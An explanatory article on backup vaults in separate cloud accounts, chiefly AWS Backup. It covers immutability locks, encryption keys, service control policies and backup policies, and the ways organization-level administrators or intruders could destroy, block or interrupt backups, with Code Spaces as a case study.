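# Backup Vaults in Separate Cloud Accounts and the Power of Organization Administrators

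## Accounts, organizations and backup vaults in the three large clouds

Companies that run their systems on a public cloud often keep their backups there too. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud all sell a backup service that stores the copies in a container called a vault, and all three offer a setting that stops anyone from deleting the copies early. As a further precaution, many companies put the vault in a separate cloud account from the production systems it protects. However, that account usually belongs to the same company-wide structure as production, and a few people or programs have authority over the whole structure.

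### Accounts and the layer above them

AWS defines an account as a container for resources, such as virtual servers, disks, databases and stored files. Accounts are distinct from logins, which are either users, with long-lived credentials, or roles, which provide short-lived credentials to anyone allowed to assume them. An account typically contains many users and roles. It also has a root user, which comes with the account and has full permissions inside it. A login in one account has no permissions over resources in another unless someone grants them, which is one reason AWS recommends that customers spread their systems over several accounts.

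Azure's equivalent of an AWS account is the subscription, as Microsoft explains in a guide for AWS users. Resources in a subscription are organized into resource groups, and permissions can be set on either. Google Cloud's nearest equivalent is the project, though the match is looser. According to Microsoft's *Azure for Google Cloud Professionals*, a project resembles a subscription in its billing, quotas and limits but works more like a resource group in practice.

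Each provider also has a layer above these containers, through which a company manages them together. On AWS this is the organization, a tree with a root at the top, organizational units (groups of accounts) below it, and accounts at the ends. The account that created the organization is the management account, and all the others are member accounts. The management account can create accounts, remove them, and attach policies to any part of the tree. AWS describes it as the organization's "ultimate owner", and a company cannot later make a different account the management account.

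AWS service control policies limit what users and roles in member accounts may do. They have no effect on the management account, which is the most powerful account in the organization. AWS advises customers to keep their resources out of that account and to give routine work to delegated administrators, which are member accounts that take on some of its duties.

Authority in Azure comes from the tenant rather than from a management account. The tenant is the company's directory of users, groups and applications in Entra, Microsoft's identity service. All of its subscriptions belong to a single tree of management groups under one root management group. Microsoft's *What are Azure management groups?* explains that nobody has access to the root group by default, but that a Global Administrator, the tenant's highest role, can elevate their own access to it. They can then give any Azure role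 to anyone, including ownership of the root group to themselves, and any role they assign at the root applies to every subscription in the tenant.

Google Cloud's hierarchy runs from the organization through optional folders to projects. A role granted at the top applies to everything below it, and Google Cloud's *About resource hierarchy* states that organization administrators can view and manage every project in the company. By default, the super admin of the company's Google Workspace or Cloud Identity account, which holds staff identities, can assign the Organization Administrator role.

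| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container for resources | Account | Subscription | Project |
| Grouping of containers | Organizational unit | Management group | Folder |
| Top of the tree | Organization root | Root management group of the tenant | Organization |
| Organization-level administrator | Management account | Global Administrator, after elevating access | Organization Administrator |
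| Central limits | Service control policies | Azure Policy and role assignments | Organization policies and inherited access policies |

The rows match only roughly. On AWS, authority over the organization belongs to a particular account, so anyone with enough permissions in that account has it. On Azure and Google Cloud, it belongs to roles that particular identities hold. The limits also differ. An AWS service control policy never grants a permission and only filters what other policies allow, whereas Azure splits that work between rules about resources and role assignments.

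### Vaults and immutability locks

AWS's *Backup vaults* defines a backup vault as a container that stores and organizes backups. Each backup is a recovery point, which AWS's *Backup creation, maintenance, and restore* (2025) defines as the content of one resource, such as a disk or a database table, at a specified time. The vault is itself an object in an account, subscription or project, with a name, settings and access rules.

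Cloud providers often store backup data outside the customer's own accounts. Azure Backup keeps vaulted data in a subscription and tenant that Microsoft manages, and Google Cloud keeps it in one of its own projects, where the customer's users can neither see nor open the underlying storage. AWS does something similar for one kind of vault, the logically air-gapped vault. A customer's administrator therefore cannot wipe the storage directly and has to send a request to the backup service.

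This separation alone protects backups less than it seems to, because backup services accept requests to delete. Microsoft says that Azure Backup isolates data from production but still permits management operations that remove recovery points. An intruder with the right permissions can use those operations just as the owner can.

An immutability lock blocks that route. Each recovery point has a retention period, which is how long the company intends to keep it. Once a lock is in force, the service rejects any request, from any user, to delete a recovery point or shorten its retention before that period ends. On AWS this includes requests from the root user, and AWS says that even it cannot remove the strictest form of the lock, compliance mode, after a grace period.

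All three providers offer a protection that an authorized user can still undo and a stricter one that nobody can. An Azure vault's immutability setting can be disabled, enabled, or enabled and locked, and only the last is irreversible. In AWS, users with sufficient permission can lift governance mode, while compliance mode becomes permanent after a grace period of at least three days. In Google Cloud, the customer sets a minimum enforced retention of between one day and 99 years and can also set a date on which the lock takes effect. Until that date the minimum can be raised or lowered, but afterward even the project's owner can only raise it.

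The trial periods exist because an irreversible lock also prevents owners from correcting their own mistakes. AWS warns that a recovery point with retention set to "Always" will stay in a compliance-mode vault forever after the grace period ends, and the customer will keep paying to store it.

### Code Spaces, 2014

The history of Code Spaces, a source code hosting company that ran on AWS, illustrates the case for keeping backups in a separate account. On June 17, 2014, the company's servers were hit by a flood of hostile traffic, a familiar kind of attack. But an intruder had also gained access to its AWS control panel, the web console it used to manage its servers and storage, and had left messages there with a Hotmail address. Whoever answered at that address demanded a large fee to end the attack. *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014) reproduces the notice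 in which the company told its customers what happened next.

Staff found that the intruder lacked the private keys needed to log in to the company's servers and, as far as they could tell, had not entered any of them. But the intruder had already created spare logins to the control panel, and began deleting things from it when staff changed the passwords. By the time the company regained control, the intruder had deleted every disk snapshot, storage bucket and machine image, along with some of the live disks and servers. The episode took 12 hours.

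Customers could still export their Git repositories and one group of older Subversion repositories, but no backups of them remained. In its notice, Code Spaces said that it could not afford the repairs and refunds and would cease trading. Goldman (2014), in *Code Spaces Destroyed by Cyber Attack*, reported the shutdown as permanent. The notice does not explain how the intruder first got in.

The company counted "offsite backups" among its losses. Network Computing's *Code Spaces* argued that storage in several AWS regions should not count as several locations while one console controls them all. It also suggested letting only one special account delete backups and keeping that account's key fob in the office safe.

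The providers now recommend something close to this. A reference design that AWS published in May 2026 gives production its own accounts and puts the vault in a separate recovery account. A third environment, with no network path to production, is used to restore backups and check that they are clean. Someone who takes over a production login cannot change the controls in the recovery account. Google Cloud describes a comparable model, in which one central project holds the vaults for many others. ITOps Times noted when these vaults were introduced that a backup in a different project survives even if its source project is deleted. An intruder with the same access as the one at Code Spaces, but limited to the production console, could still have wrecked production but could not have reached the backups.

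### What a lock does not cover

In AWS's reference design, all of these accounts belong to a single AWS organization. This is largely for convenience, since AWS requires accounts to be in the same organization before a company can manage their backups together. An older AWS walkthrough uses the management account to turn on copying between accounts, create a role, a vault and an encryption key in both the source and destination accounts, and write the policy that sends a daily backup from one to the other. This setup is quick to build, and the login used to build it keeps authority over every part.

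Keeping backups in a separate account therefore protects them from an intruder in the production account, but not from someone with authority over both accounts. That could be an administrator who makes a mistake, a thief with an administrator's credentials, or a program that runs with the same permissions. An immutability lock stops them only in part, because it applies to commands that reach the backup service. AWS states, for example, that Vault Lock governs actions taken through AWS Backup. An organization-level administrator can also use other services to change the policies on the account that holds the vault, remove the account from the organization, or close it.

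The plainest official admission of this concerns snapshots of single disks, which have their own lock. AWS's *Amazon EBS snapshot lock concepts* states that no user can remove a compliance-mode lock once its cooling-off period is over, and that the only way to delete such a snapshot before the lock expires is to close the AWS account. Similarly, AWS deletes the contents of a locked backup vault if the account stays closed for 90 days. In both cases, the data is deleted without anyone removing the lock.

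A lock can still be useful against an organization-level administrator, because it may delay a loss that it cannot prevent. The intruder at Code Spaces needed less than 12 hours to erase every backup. Destroying a vault in compliance mode by closing its account takes 90 days, and the company can notice the closure and reopen the account at any point in that time.

### Three effects on backups

An organization-level administrator can harm backups in three distinct ways, and the same command may be grave in one respect and harmless in another.

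The first is destruction, the loss of stored backups before their retention ends. This happened at Code Spaces, and immutability locks exist to prevent it. Destroyed data cannot be recovered, so the important facts about any destructive action are how long it takes to complete and whether anyone can reverse it before then.

The second is loss of access, where the backups are intact but the company cannot restore from them. AWS documents a small example. A backup of a virtual server depends on a machine image, which a user with the right permission can disable. Nobody can then restore the server from that image until someone enables it again, even if the backup is in a locked vault. Loss of access is often reversible in this way, but a company under attack may not have the hours or days needed to reverse it.

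The third is interruption, in which existing backups stay where they are but new ones stop arriving. The lock offers almost no protection against this. The AWS management account can switch off the setting that lets accounts copy backups to one another, which stops new copies between accounts and leaves stored ones untouched. Azure's immutable vaults let an administrator stop protecting a machine, provided the existing backups remain. The lock's own settings can also contribute to an interruption, because AWS Backup fails any job whose retention period is shorter than the vault's minimum. If someone edits a backup plan to keep copies for five days in a vault that requires seven, those jobs will fail.

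Interruption is the mildest of the three for a day or two. But a lock protects a backup only until its retention ends, and then the service deletes the backup on schedule. Google Cloud's documentation gives the example of a plan that keeps each backup for seven days. If new backups stopped arriving under that plan and nobody noticed, the vault would be empty a week after the last backup, without anyone sending a delete command.

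## How AWS Backup copies, locks and encrypts backups in a separate account

Suppose a company has a production account and a backup account, and AWS Backup saves a virtual disk in production every night. The backup goes into a vault in the production account, which AWS calls the source account. AWS Backup then copies it to a second vault in the backup account, the destination account. Both accounts must belong to the same organization, and cross-account backup must be turned on in the management account.

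### From the source vault to the backup account

Each rule in a backup plan sets when to back up a resource, which vault receives the backup and how long to keep it. A rule can also include a copy action, which specifies a destination vault and a separate retention period for the copy. At the scheduled time, AWS Backup creates a recovery point in the source vault and then starts a copy job. The first copy to a given vault contains everything, and later ones usually contain only what has changed. AWS says that a copy can take several hours. Until it finishes, the new backup exists only in the production account.

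The copy job runs under a role in the production account. The role needs `backup:CopyFromBackupVault` to copy the recovery point out of the source vault and `backup:CopyIntoBackupVault` to write it to the destination vault. Because the destination vault is in another account, both the role's own policy and an access policy attached to that vault must grant `backup:CopyIntoBackupVault`. If the vault's policy doesn't grant it, AWS Backup denies the copy.

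An access policy can let another account copy backups into a vault, but according to AWS's *Vault access policies*, AWS Backup rejects every other request from outside the vault's account, whatever the policy allows. A careless policy in the backup account therefore cannot let a production login delete backups there. To delete them, an intruder needs a login inside the backup account.

The vault's owner can allow copies from a single role, an account, an organizational unit or the entire organization. Allowing the entire organization saves work in a company with hundreds of accounts, but an intruder in any of them could then send unwanted copies to the vault. If the vault is locked, the owner has to keep and pay for those copies until they expire.

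AWS Backup does not restore across accounts, so staff have to copy a backup from the backup account to production or another target account before restoring it there. A recovery plan should allow time for that second copy job, which may also take hours.

AWS Key Management Service (KMS) holds the keys that encrypt backups, and each vault has a key assigned to it. For resource types that AWS Backup manages fully, such as S3 file storage, the source vault's key encrypts the original backup, while a disk snapshot inherits the disk's key. According to AWS, the destination vault's key encrypts the copy in both cases. An intruder who destroys the production keys can therefore make the backups in production unreadable, but not the copies. Copies of a few types of database cluster, including Aurora, are unencrypted if the original was.

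If a customer does not choose an encryption key, AWS services often use an AWS managed key, which AWS creates in the customer's account. The customer cannot edit this key's policy to give a second account access, so AWS does not support cross-account copies of disks and most databases encrypted with it. The customer has to re-encrypt them with a customer managed key, which it creates and controls itself. The destination vault also needs a customer managed key for these copies.

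### What a lock enforces

A request to lock the destination vault can include up to three numbers, according to AWS's *PutBackupVaultLockConfiguration*. Two set the minimum and maximum retention. The third, `ChangeableForDays`, sets the length of the grace period. If the request includes it, the vault is in compliance mode and the lock becomes permanent when the grace period ends; otherwise, the vault is in governance mode. For example, setting the value to 30 at 8 p.m. on January 1 makes the lock permanent at 8 p.m. on January 31.

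The grace period can last from 72 hours to 36,500 days, about a century. Until the lock date, users with permission can change or remove the lock, so a vault in compliance mode is no safer than one in governance mode. AWS Backup lists a vault as locked as soon as someone creates the lock, so an auditor has to check the lock date as well as the mode.

In either mode, AWS Backup blocks everyone, including the root user, from deleting backups or changing their retention. This applies during the grace period too, so anyone who wants to delete a backup then has to remove the lock first. After the lock date, AWS Backup also blocks changes to the lock itself and allows the vault to be deleted only if it contains no recovery points.

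The minimum and maximum apply to new jobs, which fail if their retention is outside the range. Both settings are optional in most cases, but without a minimum, someone who can edit the backup plan in production could cut the retention of each new copy to one day, and the lock would protect each copy for only that day. With a minimum of 35 days, the same edit makes the jobs fail, which at least leaves a record. A maximum limits how long an unwanted copy can stay in the vault.

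For some resources, AWS Backup keeps a continuous recovery point, a growing record from which the company can restore the resource to any moment in a recent period. In an unlocked vault, a user can detach this record from its source, which keeps the old data but stops adding new data. AWS's *Primary backups to logically air-gapped vaults* states that locked vaults do not support this operation.

Neither mode extends the life of a backup that is about to expire, but an AWS legal hold keeps chosen recovery points until someone releases it. AWS's *How do I delete recovery points that are under a legal hold* notes that releasing one requires only the `CancelLegalHold` permission. A hold can preserve evidence after an attack, but an administrator with that permission can release it.

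### Gaps in the lock

Recovery points already in the vault when it is locked keep their existing retention periods. Suppose a company has been keeping backups for 7 days and then locks the vault with a minimum retention of 35 days. Nobody can delete the older backups early, but they will still expire after 7 days. The vault will hold 35 days of history only after 35 days of new backups.

A wider gap affects backups of virtual servers and their disks. AWS Backup manages them, but they exist as images and snapshots in Amazon EC2, the service that runs the servers. AWS lists three EC2 commands that still work on these backups in a locked vault. `DisableImage` temporarily blocks restores from a server image, `ModifySnapshotAttribute` can share a disk snapshot with another account, and `ModifySnapshotTier` can move a snapshot to a different storage tier.

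None of these destroys a backup. EC2 does not delete snapshots that AWS Backup manages, and AWS documents a similar restriction for server images, with an error message directing the user to AWS Backup. But an intruder who shares a snapshot can still steal data from a vault that looks secure.

AWS recommends denying the three commands through ordinary permissions or service control policies. The denials for sharing and tier changes must exempt the roles that run the backup plans, because AWS Backup uses the same commands to make cross-account copies and move backups to cold storage. Without this exemption, the copies will stop.

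### Logically air-gapped vaults

AWS introduced logically air-gapped vaults in August 2024. The customer creates the vault in its own account, but AWS Backup stores the contents in an account that the service owns. The EC2 commands above act on the customer's own images and snapshots, which include disk backups in a standard vault, so they should not be able to reach disk backups in an air-gapped vault.

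An air-gapped vault is always in compliance mode and has no grace period. In the sample output in AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*, the vault's creation date and lock date are identical to the millisecond. The customer must set a minimum retention of at least 7 days and a maximum retention when creating the vault, and nobody can correct these settings afterward. The customer can share the vault with chosen accounts, or arrange for a group of approvers to open it if the owning account is lost.

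At first these vaults could hold only copies of backups already in a standard vault. On November 17, 2025, AWS (2025) announced that customers could back up to them directly. The vault must be in the same account and Region (a geographic group of data centers) as the resource. For S3, the EFS file service and other fully managed types, AWS Backup writes the backup straight to the vault.

For servers, disks and Aurora databases, AWS Backup makes a temporary recovery point in a standard vault, copies it to the air-gapped vault and then deletes the temporary one. Until the copy finishes, only the standard vault protects the newest backup, so AWS suggests locking that vault too. If the copy fails, the temporary recovery point stays in the standard vault for its normal retention period.

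If a disk is encrypted with an AWS managed key, AWS Backup cannot copy the disk's backup to the air-gapped vault, so it skips the copy. The job ends as "Completed with issues" and the backup stays in the standard vault. A company that watches only for failed jobs could wrongly believe for months that its disks had air-gapped backups.

Security tools can cause a similar problem. While copying a server image, AWS Backup briefly shares it with the service's own account, and this appears in the customer's logs as sharing outside the organization. Some companies run software that automatically reverses such sharing, which AWS warns will make the copy fail unless the company sets the software to ignore events that AWS Backup started.

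AWS now argues that direct backup makes a separate backup account unnecessary for many customers. Its blog post *Streamline ransomware protection while reducing cost with logically air-gapped vault primary backup* points out that the data already sits outside the workload account and that a central backup account can run into a fixed limit of 30 cross-Region copy jobs per vault. The argument holds for deletion, since even an administrator of the production account cannot delete backups in the vault.

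Direct backups protect access less well because the production account still owns the vault. An intruder who takes over that account can lock the company out of the usual way to restore. AWS therefore recommends setting up multi-party approval before relying on direct backups. A company that cares more about separation than cost can still add a copy to another account.

### Encryption keys as a way to lose a backup

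Vault Lock applies to AWS Backup, but the encryption keys are managed in KMS, a separate service with its own permissions. If someone deletes a locked vault's key, all of its recovery points remain but become unreadable.

KMS deletes a key after a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, chosen by the person who schedules the deletion. The default is 30 days, and the actual wait can be up to 24 hours longer. The key stops working as soon as the period begins, but until it ends, someone with permission can cancel the deletion and recover the key. After that, AWS says, data encrypted under the key is unrecoverable. For the symmetric keys that backup vaults use, even a company that supplied its own key material and kept a copy cannot recreate a key that decrypts the old backups. KMS does not track how much data depends on a key, so it cannot warn that a deletion will make a year of backups unreadable.

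Disabling a key blocks access in the same way, but someone can enable it again at any time. AWS's *Troubleshooting stopped cross-Region automated backups* describes the effect on a related feature, the automated backups that AWS's database service, RDS, replicates to another Region. If someone disables or deletes the key, RDS stops replicating. It keeps the existing backups for their full retention period, but nobody can restore them without the old key.

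Key permissions can also interrupt new backups. Jobs can fail if the key's policy denies access to AWS Backup. It can be worse if the role that runs the job has no access to the key, because AWS says the job succeeds without backing up the objects. A test restore would reveal the missing objects, which a list of completed jobs would not show.

Customers can delete customer managed keys, but not AWS managed keys or AWS owned keys. A key's administrators can usually schedule its deletion. Where a company controls its keys through ordinary account permissions, AWS's *Control access to key deletion* (2026) says that anyone with full administrator access or full access to KMS can do so too. In most accounts, that includes the people who run the account. AWS does not let anyone schedule the deletion of a key in a different account, so the backup account's administrators cannot delete a key kept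 elsewhere.

An air-gapped vault uses an AWS owned key by default. AWS Backup creates a separate key for each vault, outside the customer's control, and deletes it only after the customer has deleted the empty vault. Standard vaults do not have this option. A standard vault that receives disk copies from another account needs a customer managed key, which somebody in the company can delete. This is a strong reason to prefer an air-gapped vault for disks, and it is not visible from the lock settings alone.

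Since November 6, 2025, AWS (2025) has also let customers use their own keys for air-gapped vaults, mainly for companies whose regulators require control over encryption. AWS still recommends its own key. For companies that must use theirs, it advises against a key from the same account except for testing, and suggests one from an account in a second organization set up for recovery. Nobody can change a vault's key after the vault is created.

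According to AWS's blog post on the feature, the key can also be kept in a central key account in the same organization, which is easier to run. This protects the key from the backup account's administrator but not from an organization-level administrator who can enter the key account. Keeping the key in another organization prevents that access but adds some complexity. The key's policy must list the roles that will copy and restore the backups, and AWS says missing permissions on keys and roles are among the most common causes of failed copies.

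A company can make a customer managed key harder to destroy by requiring the full 30-day wait before deletion, or by denying deletion to anyone who has not signed in with a second authentication factor. In April 2026, AWS added a condition that can block the deletion or disabling of recently used keys (AWS, 2026). This suits a backup vault, which uses its key whenever a new copy arrives. But anyone who can edit the key's policy can remove the condition first, so the permission to edit that policy needs as much protection as the permission to delete the key.

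### One backup in six vaults

Suppose a copy of the production disk arrives in the backup account on day 0 with a retention period of 35 days. On day 10, someone signs in as that account's administrator, with every permission inside the account and none outside it, and tries to destroy the copy. Whether they succeed depends on the vault and on where its key is.

| Vault holding the copy | Deleting the recovery point on day 10 | Deleting the vault's key |
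|---|---|---|
| Governance mode | Works after removing the lock | Not needed |
| Compliance mode, grace period ending on day 11 | Works after removing the lock | Not needed |
| Compliance mode, grace period over | Rejected until day 35 | Backup unreadable at once, lost on day 17 or 18 |
| Air-gapped, AWS owned key | Rejected until day 35 | Impossible |
| Air-gapped, customer managed key in the same account | Rejected until day 35 | Backup unreadable at once, lost on day 17 or 18 |
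| Air-gapped, customer managed key in another account | Rejected until day 35 | Rejected |

In the governance vault, the first attempt to delete the recovery point fails with the message "RecoveryPoint cannot be deleted or updated (Backup vault configured with Lock)". The administrator then removes the lock with one command and deletes the recovery point with another. *AWS Backup Vault Deleted or Vault Lock Removed*, a detection rule from the security software company Elastic, tells analysts who see a lock removed to check whether deletions followed and whether the same user deleted encryption keys.

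The same two commands also work on the compliance vault during its grace period. If the administrator had waited until day 12, the day after the lock date, the request to remove the lock would have failed. AWS's *DeleteBackupVaultLockConfiguration* lists the error as `InvalidRequestException`. The grace period is therefore a weak point in a new backup account, and the company should watch the account closely until the period ends.

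Once the grace period is over, the administrator cannot delete the recovery point, so the vault's key becomes the main target. With the shortest waiting period, KMS deletes the key about 17 days before the recovery point would have expired. The company has 7 to 8 days to notice and cancel the deletion. If nobody interferes with the key, AWS Backup deletes the recovery point within 8 hours after it expires.

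In all three standard vaults, the administrator could also share the disk snapshot with an outside account without moving it. If the copy is in an air-gapped vault and encrypted with an AWS owned key or a key held in another account, no AWS Backup or KMS command from inside the backup account can destroy it before day 35. Closing the account is still possible, with its 90-day delay.

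## Policies and settings the AWS management account can change

The administrator in the last example had every permission inside the backup account and none outside it. An administrator of the management account works outside the backup account but controls the policies that apply to it and has several ways to gain access to it. They can harm backups in some ways without logging in to the backup account.

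### What SCPs and resource control policies limit

According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, a user or role in a member account can perform an action only if the account's own policies grant it and the SCPs at every level above the account allow it. If any level blocks the action, nobody in the account can perform it, including the root user and users with full administrator rights. An SCP is therefore a strong defense against an intruder in a member account.

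SCPs do not restrict service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf. They also do not affect users outside the organization to whom a resource's owner has granted access.

Resource control policies (RCPs) partly fill that second gap. An RCP limits what anyone can do to a resource in a member account, whichever account they belong to. But AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* lists S3 and KMS as supported services, and not AWS Backup. A company can therefore use an RCP to limit who may use the customer managed key that encrypts a vault, but not who may act on the vault.

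SCPs never apply to users and roles in the management account, and RCPs never apply to resources there. Both can still affect a management account user who accesses a member account. If the user assumes a role in the backup account, the SCPs that cover that account apply, because the role belongs to the backup account. If the user tries to use a key in a member account directly, the RCPs that cover that account apply.

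An administrator of the management account can get around an SCP or RCP by editing or detaching it first. The policy adds one more step, which the company may be able to see in its logs.

### How a ban on deletion disappears

Suppose a company puts its backup account in its own organizational unit and attaches an SCP that denies the AWS Backup commands `DeleteRecoveryPoint`, `DeleteBackupVault` and `DeleteBackupVaultLockConfiguration`, which removes a lock. Elastic recommends using an SCP to restrict the last two to emergency roles. The account contains one vault in governance mode and one in compliance mode whose grace period is over. While the SCP is in force, nobody signed in to the backup account can delete a backup from either vault.

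A user in the management account then detaches the SCP. No backup changes and no job fails, but an administrator of the backup account can now remove the governance lock and delete every recovery point it protected.

Changing an organization policy can't loosen the lock on a compliance vault, because the lock is a property of the vault. AWS Backup still rejects early deletions, retention changes and changes to the lock. Organization policies can restrict new locks, however. *How to enforce Minimum and Maximum Retention Periods*, an article on AWS's question-and-answer site, re:Post, gives a service control policy (SCP) that requires every new lock to have a minimum retention of exactly 7 days and a maximum of exactly 90. The SCP doesn't affect existing locks.

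Detaching the SCP can still remove some of the compliance vault's protection. The lock does not prevent the deletion of encryption keys or the sharing of disk snapshots, so many companies would use the SCP to deny both. Once it is detached, an administrator of the backup account can do both again.

The management account can also lift the SCP's restrictions without detaching it. It can edit the SCP's text, which leaves the list of attached policies unchanged, or move the backup account to an organizational unit without the SCP. An alarm triggered only by the `DetachPolicy` command would miss both changes.

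The most drastic option is to disable SCPs for the whole organization, which detaches every SCP from every account and organizational unit. If someone enables them again, AWS attaches only its default policy, FullAWSAccess, which allows everything. Staff then have to reattach the others by hand, so they need a record of where each policy was attached, preferably kept outside the organization.

None of these changes harms a backup by itself, so they could go unnoticed for months, until someone reviews the policies or reads the logs.

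### Using an SCP to block access or stop copies

The management account can also do harm by restricting access. AWS warns that if a company removes FullAWSAccess without a suitable replacement, all actions from its member accounts will fail. Doing this to the backup account alone, or attaching an SCP that denies everything there, would prevent staff in that account from restoring or copying the backups.

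New copies could keep arriving while nobody could open the vault. SCPs cannot restrict the service-linked role that AWS Backup uses to perform the copy in the destination account, and the role that starts the job is in the production account. Copy jobs could therefore appear successful, and because staff rarely sign in to a backup account, they might discover the problem only when they needed to restore something. The management account can undo this by restoring the old policy, provided the company still controls that account.

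An SCP on the production account can instead interrupt copies to the vault. AWS recommends using SCPs to limit where accounts may send their backups, because once cross-account backup is on, any user in a member account can make that account a destination. One of its sample policies allows copies only to vaults whose names start with `cab-` in one account and to the vault `fort-knox` in another. If someone changed the vault's account number in a policy like this, production's copies to it would be denied. This should be easier to notice, because the copy jobs would fail. The nightly backups in production would still succeed, though, so an alarm that covers only backup jobs would not go off.

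### Backup policies

Many companies create their backup plans centrally by writing a backup policy in the management account and attaching it to the organization, an organizational unit or a single account. AWS combines all the policies that apply to an account into one effective policy, as AWS's *Backup policies* explains, and the result appears in the account as a backup plan. Staff in the account can see the plan but cannot change it.

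A production administrator cannot weaken the backup plan, but cannot repair it either. According to AWS's *Attaching and detaching backup policies*, a single command detaches a policy, and the change takes effect immediately. The policy then no longer applies to any account below the point where it was detached, which interrupts backups in those accounts.

An administrator can get the same result with a much smaller edit. A backup policy must name the vault that receives the backups and the role that creates them. According to AWS re:Post's *How do I troubleshoot a backup policy that doesn't create jobs*, AWS Backup does not check whether either name is correct or exists in the member accounts. A one-letter mistake in the vault's name can leave an account with a plan that looks normal but creates no jobs.

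Renaming a backup plan can also stop two policies from combining. In an example from AWS, one policy keeps daily backups for 7 days across the organization, and a second changes this to 30 days for the finance department. AWS merges the two only if they use the same name for the backup plan. If someone renamed the plan in the second policy, finance's new backups would be kept for only 7 days at best. At worst, the department would have an incomplete policy, which AWS says can leave resources without backups.

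This kind of interruption can go unnoticed for a long time because many companies set alarms for failed jobs, and here no jobs run. Suppose the company keeps backups for 35 days and someone detaches the policy on day 0. On day 20, the vault still contains about 15 days of history, but the newest backup is 20 days old, so if the company lost its production data that day, it would lose 20 days of work. By about day 35 the vault would be empty, even in compliance mode.

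The central job list could also hide the problem. The management account can turn off cross-account monitoring, which stops new jobs from appearing in the combined view. However, AWS Backup keeps already finished jobs in that view for 30 days, so anyone who glanced at the list without reading the dates could think the system was still working.

Production staff can partly protect themselves by creating a local backup plan for their most important resources. The plan keeps running if an organization-level administrator detaches the organization's backup policy. To stop it, the administrator would have to enter the production account or block the plan with an SCP. Only a local plan can select individual resources by identifier, since backup policies select them by type or tag.

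### The cross-account backup switch

AWS's *UpdateGlobalSettings* documents a command that turns three organization-wide AWS Backup features on or off: cross-account backup, multi-party approval and automatic updates to delegated administrators' permissions. AWS Backup returns an error if any account other than the management account uses the command.

Turning off cross-account backup stops copies to other accounts, but AWS says copies may continue to run, and new ones may start, for up to 15 minutes afterward. Backups inside the production account continue, so the company keeps getting new recovery points, but only in the account an intruder is most likely to attack.

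Turning the switch off also makes recovery harder, because restoring into another account starts with a cross-account copy. Staff would have to restore inside the backup account or ask the management account to turn the switch back on. Logically air-gapped vaults avoid this problem if the company has shared them with a recovery account, because that account can restore directly from the vault.

Anyone watching the copy jobs should notice within a day. If nobody notices, the copies will expire one by one, as they would after a change to a backup policy. Member accounts can also check the setting themselves. The command described in AWS's *describe_global_settings* returns the state of all three switches and the time of the last update, so a small program in the backup account could run the command every hour and report any change.

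### Resource opt-in settings

AWS Backup also has an opt-in setting for each type of resource, such as disks or file systems, in each Region. Each account normally controls its own settings, but the management account's settings override them for plans created by an organization's backup policy. Local plans still use the member account's settings, so two plans in the same account can use different settings.

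According to AWS's *UpdateRegionSettings*, the opt-in setting applies if a backup plan selects resources only by tag, such as everything labeled "production". If the plan names a resource type explicitly, AWS Backup includes that type even when the setting is off. AWS's *Getting started 1* lists Aurora, Neptune and DocumentDB databases as exceptions, which need the opt-in either way.

Suppose the organization's plan selects resources by tag and someone in the management account turns off the opt-in for disks. New disk backups stop in every account that relies on that plan in that Region, while database and file system backups continue. This interruption is probably the hardest to notice, because the plan is still in place and most of its jobs succeed. A daily count of successful jobs would fall, but only a check that every resource has a recent backup would show which ones are missing. Without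 that check, the gap could last until the final disk backup expired.

Checking the settings in the production account would not help, since they would still show disks as opted in.

### Delegated administrators

AWS encourages companies to limit the number of people who use the management account. Its *Best practices for the management account* recommends checking every month or quarter who has access to the account's email address, password, second authentication factor and phone number. A company can make it practical to limit users by handing routine backup work to a delegated administrator. In the following comparison, the first four rows come from an AWS table and the last two from AWS's notes on opt-in settings and SCPs.

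| | Management account | Delegated administrator | Other member account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove delegated administrators | Yes | No | No |
| Enable cross-account management | Yes | No | No |
| Manage backup policies across accounts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monitor jobs across accounts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Override other accounts' opt-in settings | Yes | No | No |
| Restricted by SCPs | No | Yes | Yes |

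The third row needs a qualification. Registering an account as a delegated administrator lets it monitor jobs, but the account cannot edit backup policies until the management account also writes a delegation policy. AWS's example delegation policy lets the account create, edit, attach, detach and delete backup policies, including those the management account wrote, and turn off backup policies altogether.

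An intruder in a delegated administrator account could stop the organization-made backups of every other account. They would need some other permission to delete stored backups, block access to them, remove an SCP or change the cross-account setting.

Some companies let the account that holds the backups manage backup policies too. The UK's National Archives, for example, publishes code for setting up backups on AWS, and its *Organization Delegation Policy* includes a sample that delegates control of backup policies to the backup account. This is convenient because one team often runs both. But an intruder who takes over that account can stop new backups throughout the organization and attack the existing copies. Keeping the policies and the copies in separate accounts would limit what an intruder could do with one stolen login.

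The management account can register up to five delegated administrators for AWS Backup through the console, and can also remove them. Removing one does not delete or stop any backups, but the backup team loses its view of other accounts' jobs. The team would probably notice when it next opened that view. Adding one could go unnoticed for longer, because nothing changes for the existing administrators. If the new administrator account also received a delegation policy, whoever controlled that account could later interrupt backups without further access to the management account.

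### Ways into the backup account

An administrator of the management account usually needs a login in the backup account to attack stored backups directly. AWS provides several ways to get one, all of which have ordinary uses.

The management account's simplest way into a backup account is a role called `OrganizationAccountAccessRole`. When a company creates an account through AWS Organizations, AWS adds this role automatically and gives it full administrator permissions, according to AWS. The role trusts the management account, so any user there who has permission to switch roles can use it with just the backup account's number and the role's name. A company can choose a different name, but that hides the role without restricting it.

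According to AWS, existing accounts that join the organization by invitation do not get the role automatically, so someone has to create it by hand. A company that wants some distance between its backup and management accounts could therefore create the backup account separately, invite it and not add the role. It could also delete the role from an account that already has it, since it is an ordinary role.

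Deleting the role does not close the other routes into the backup account. According to AWS, its single sign-on service, IAM Identity Center, lets staff use their corporate credentials to enter the accounts assigned to them. Administrators define bundles of permissions, called permission sets, and assign them to people or groups for each account. Whoever controls these assignments can give a user administrator access to the backup account. If the company assigns access by group, someone who can add members to the right group in the corporate login system may be able to do the same without any AWS administrator rights.

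Stack sets, a feature of AWS's CloudFormation service, are a less obvious route into member accounts. A stack set creates the same resources in many accounts from one template. AWS's *Backup policy syntax and examples* recommends stack sets for creating the vaults and roles that a backup policy needs in each member account. Stack sets can also create an administrator role in each of those accounts, including one to replace a deleted `OrganizationAccountAccessRole`.

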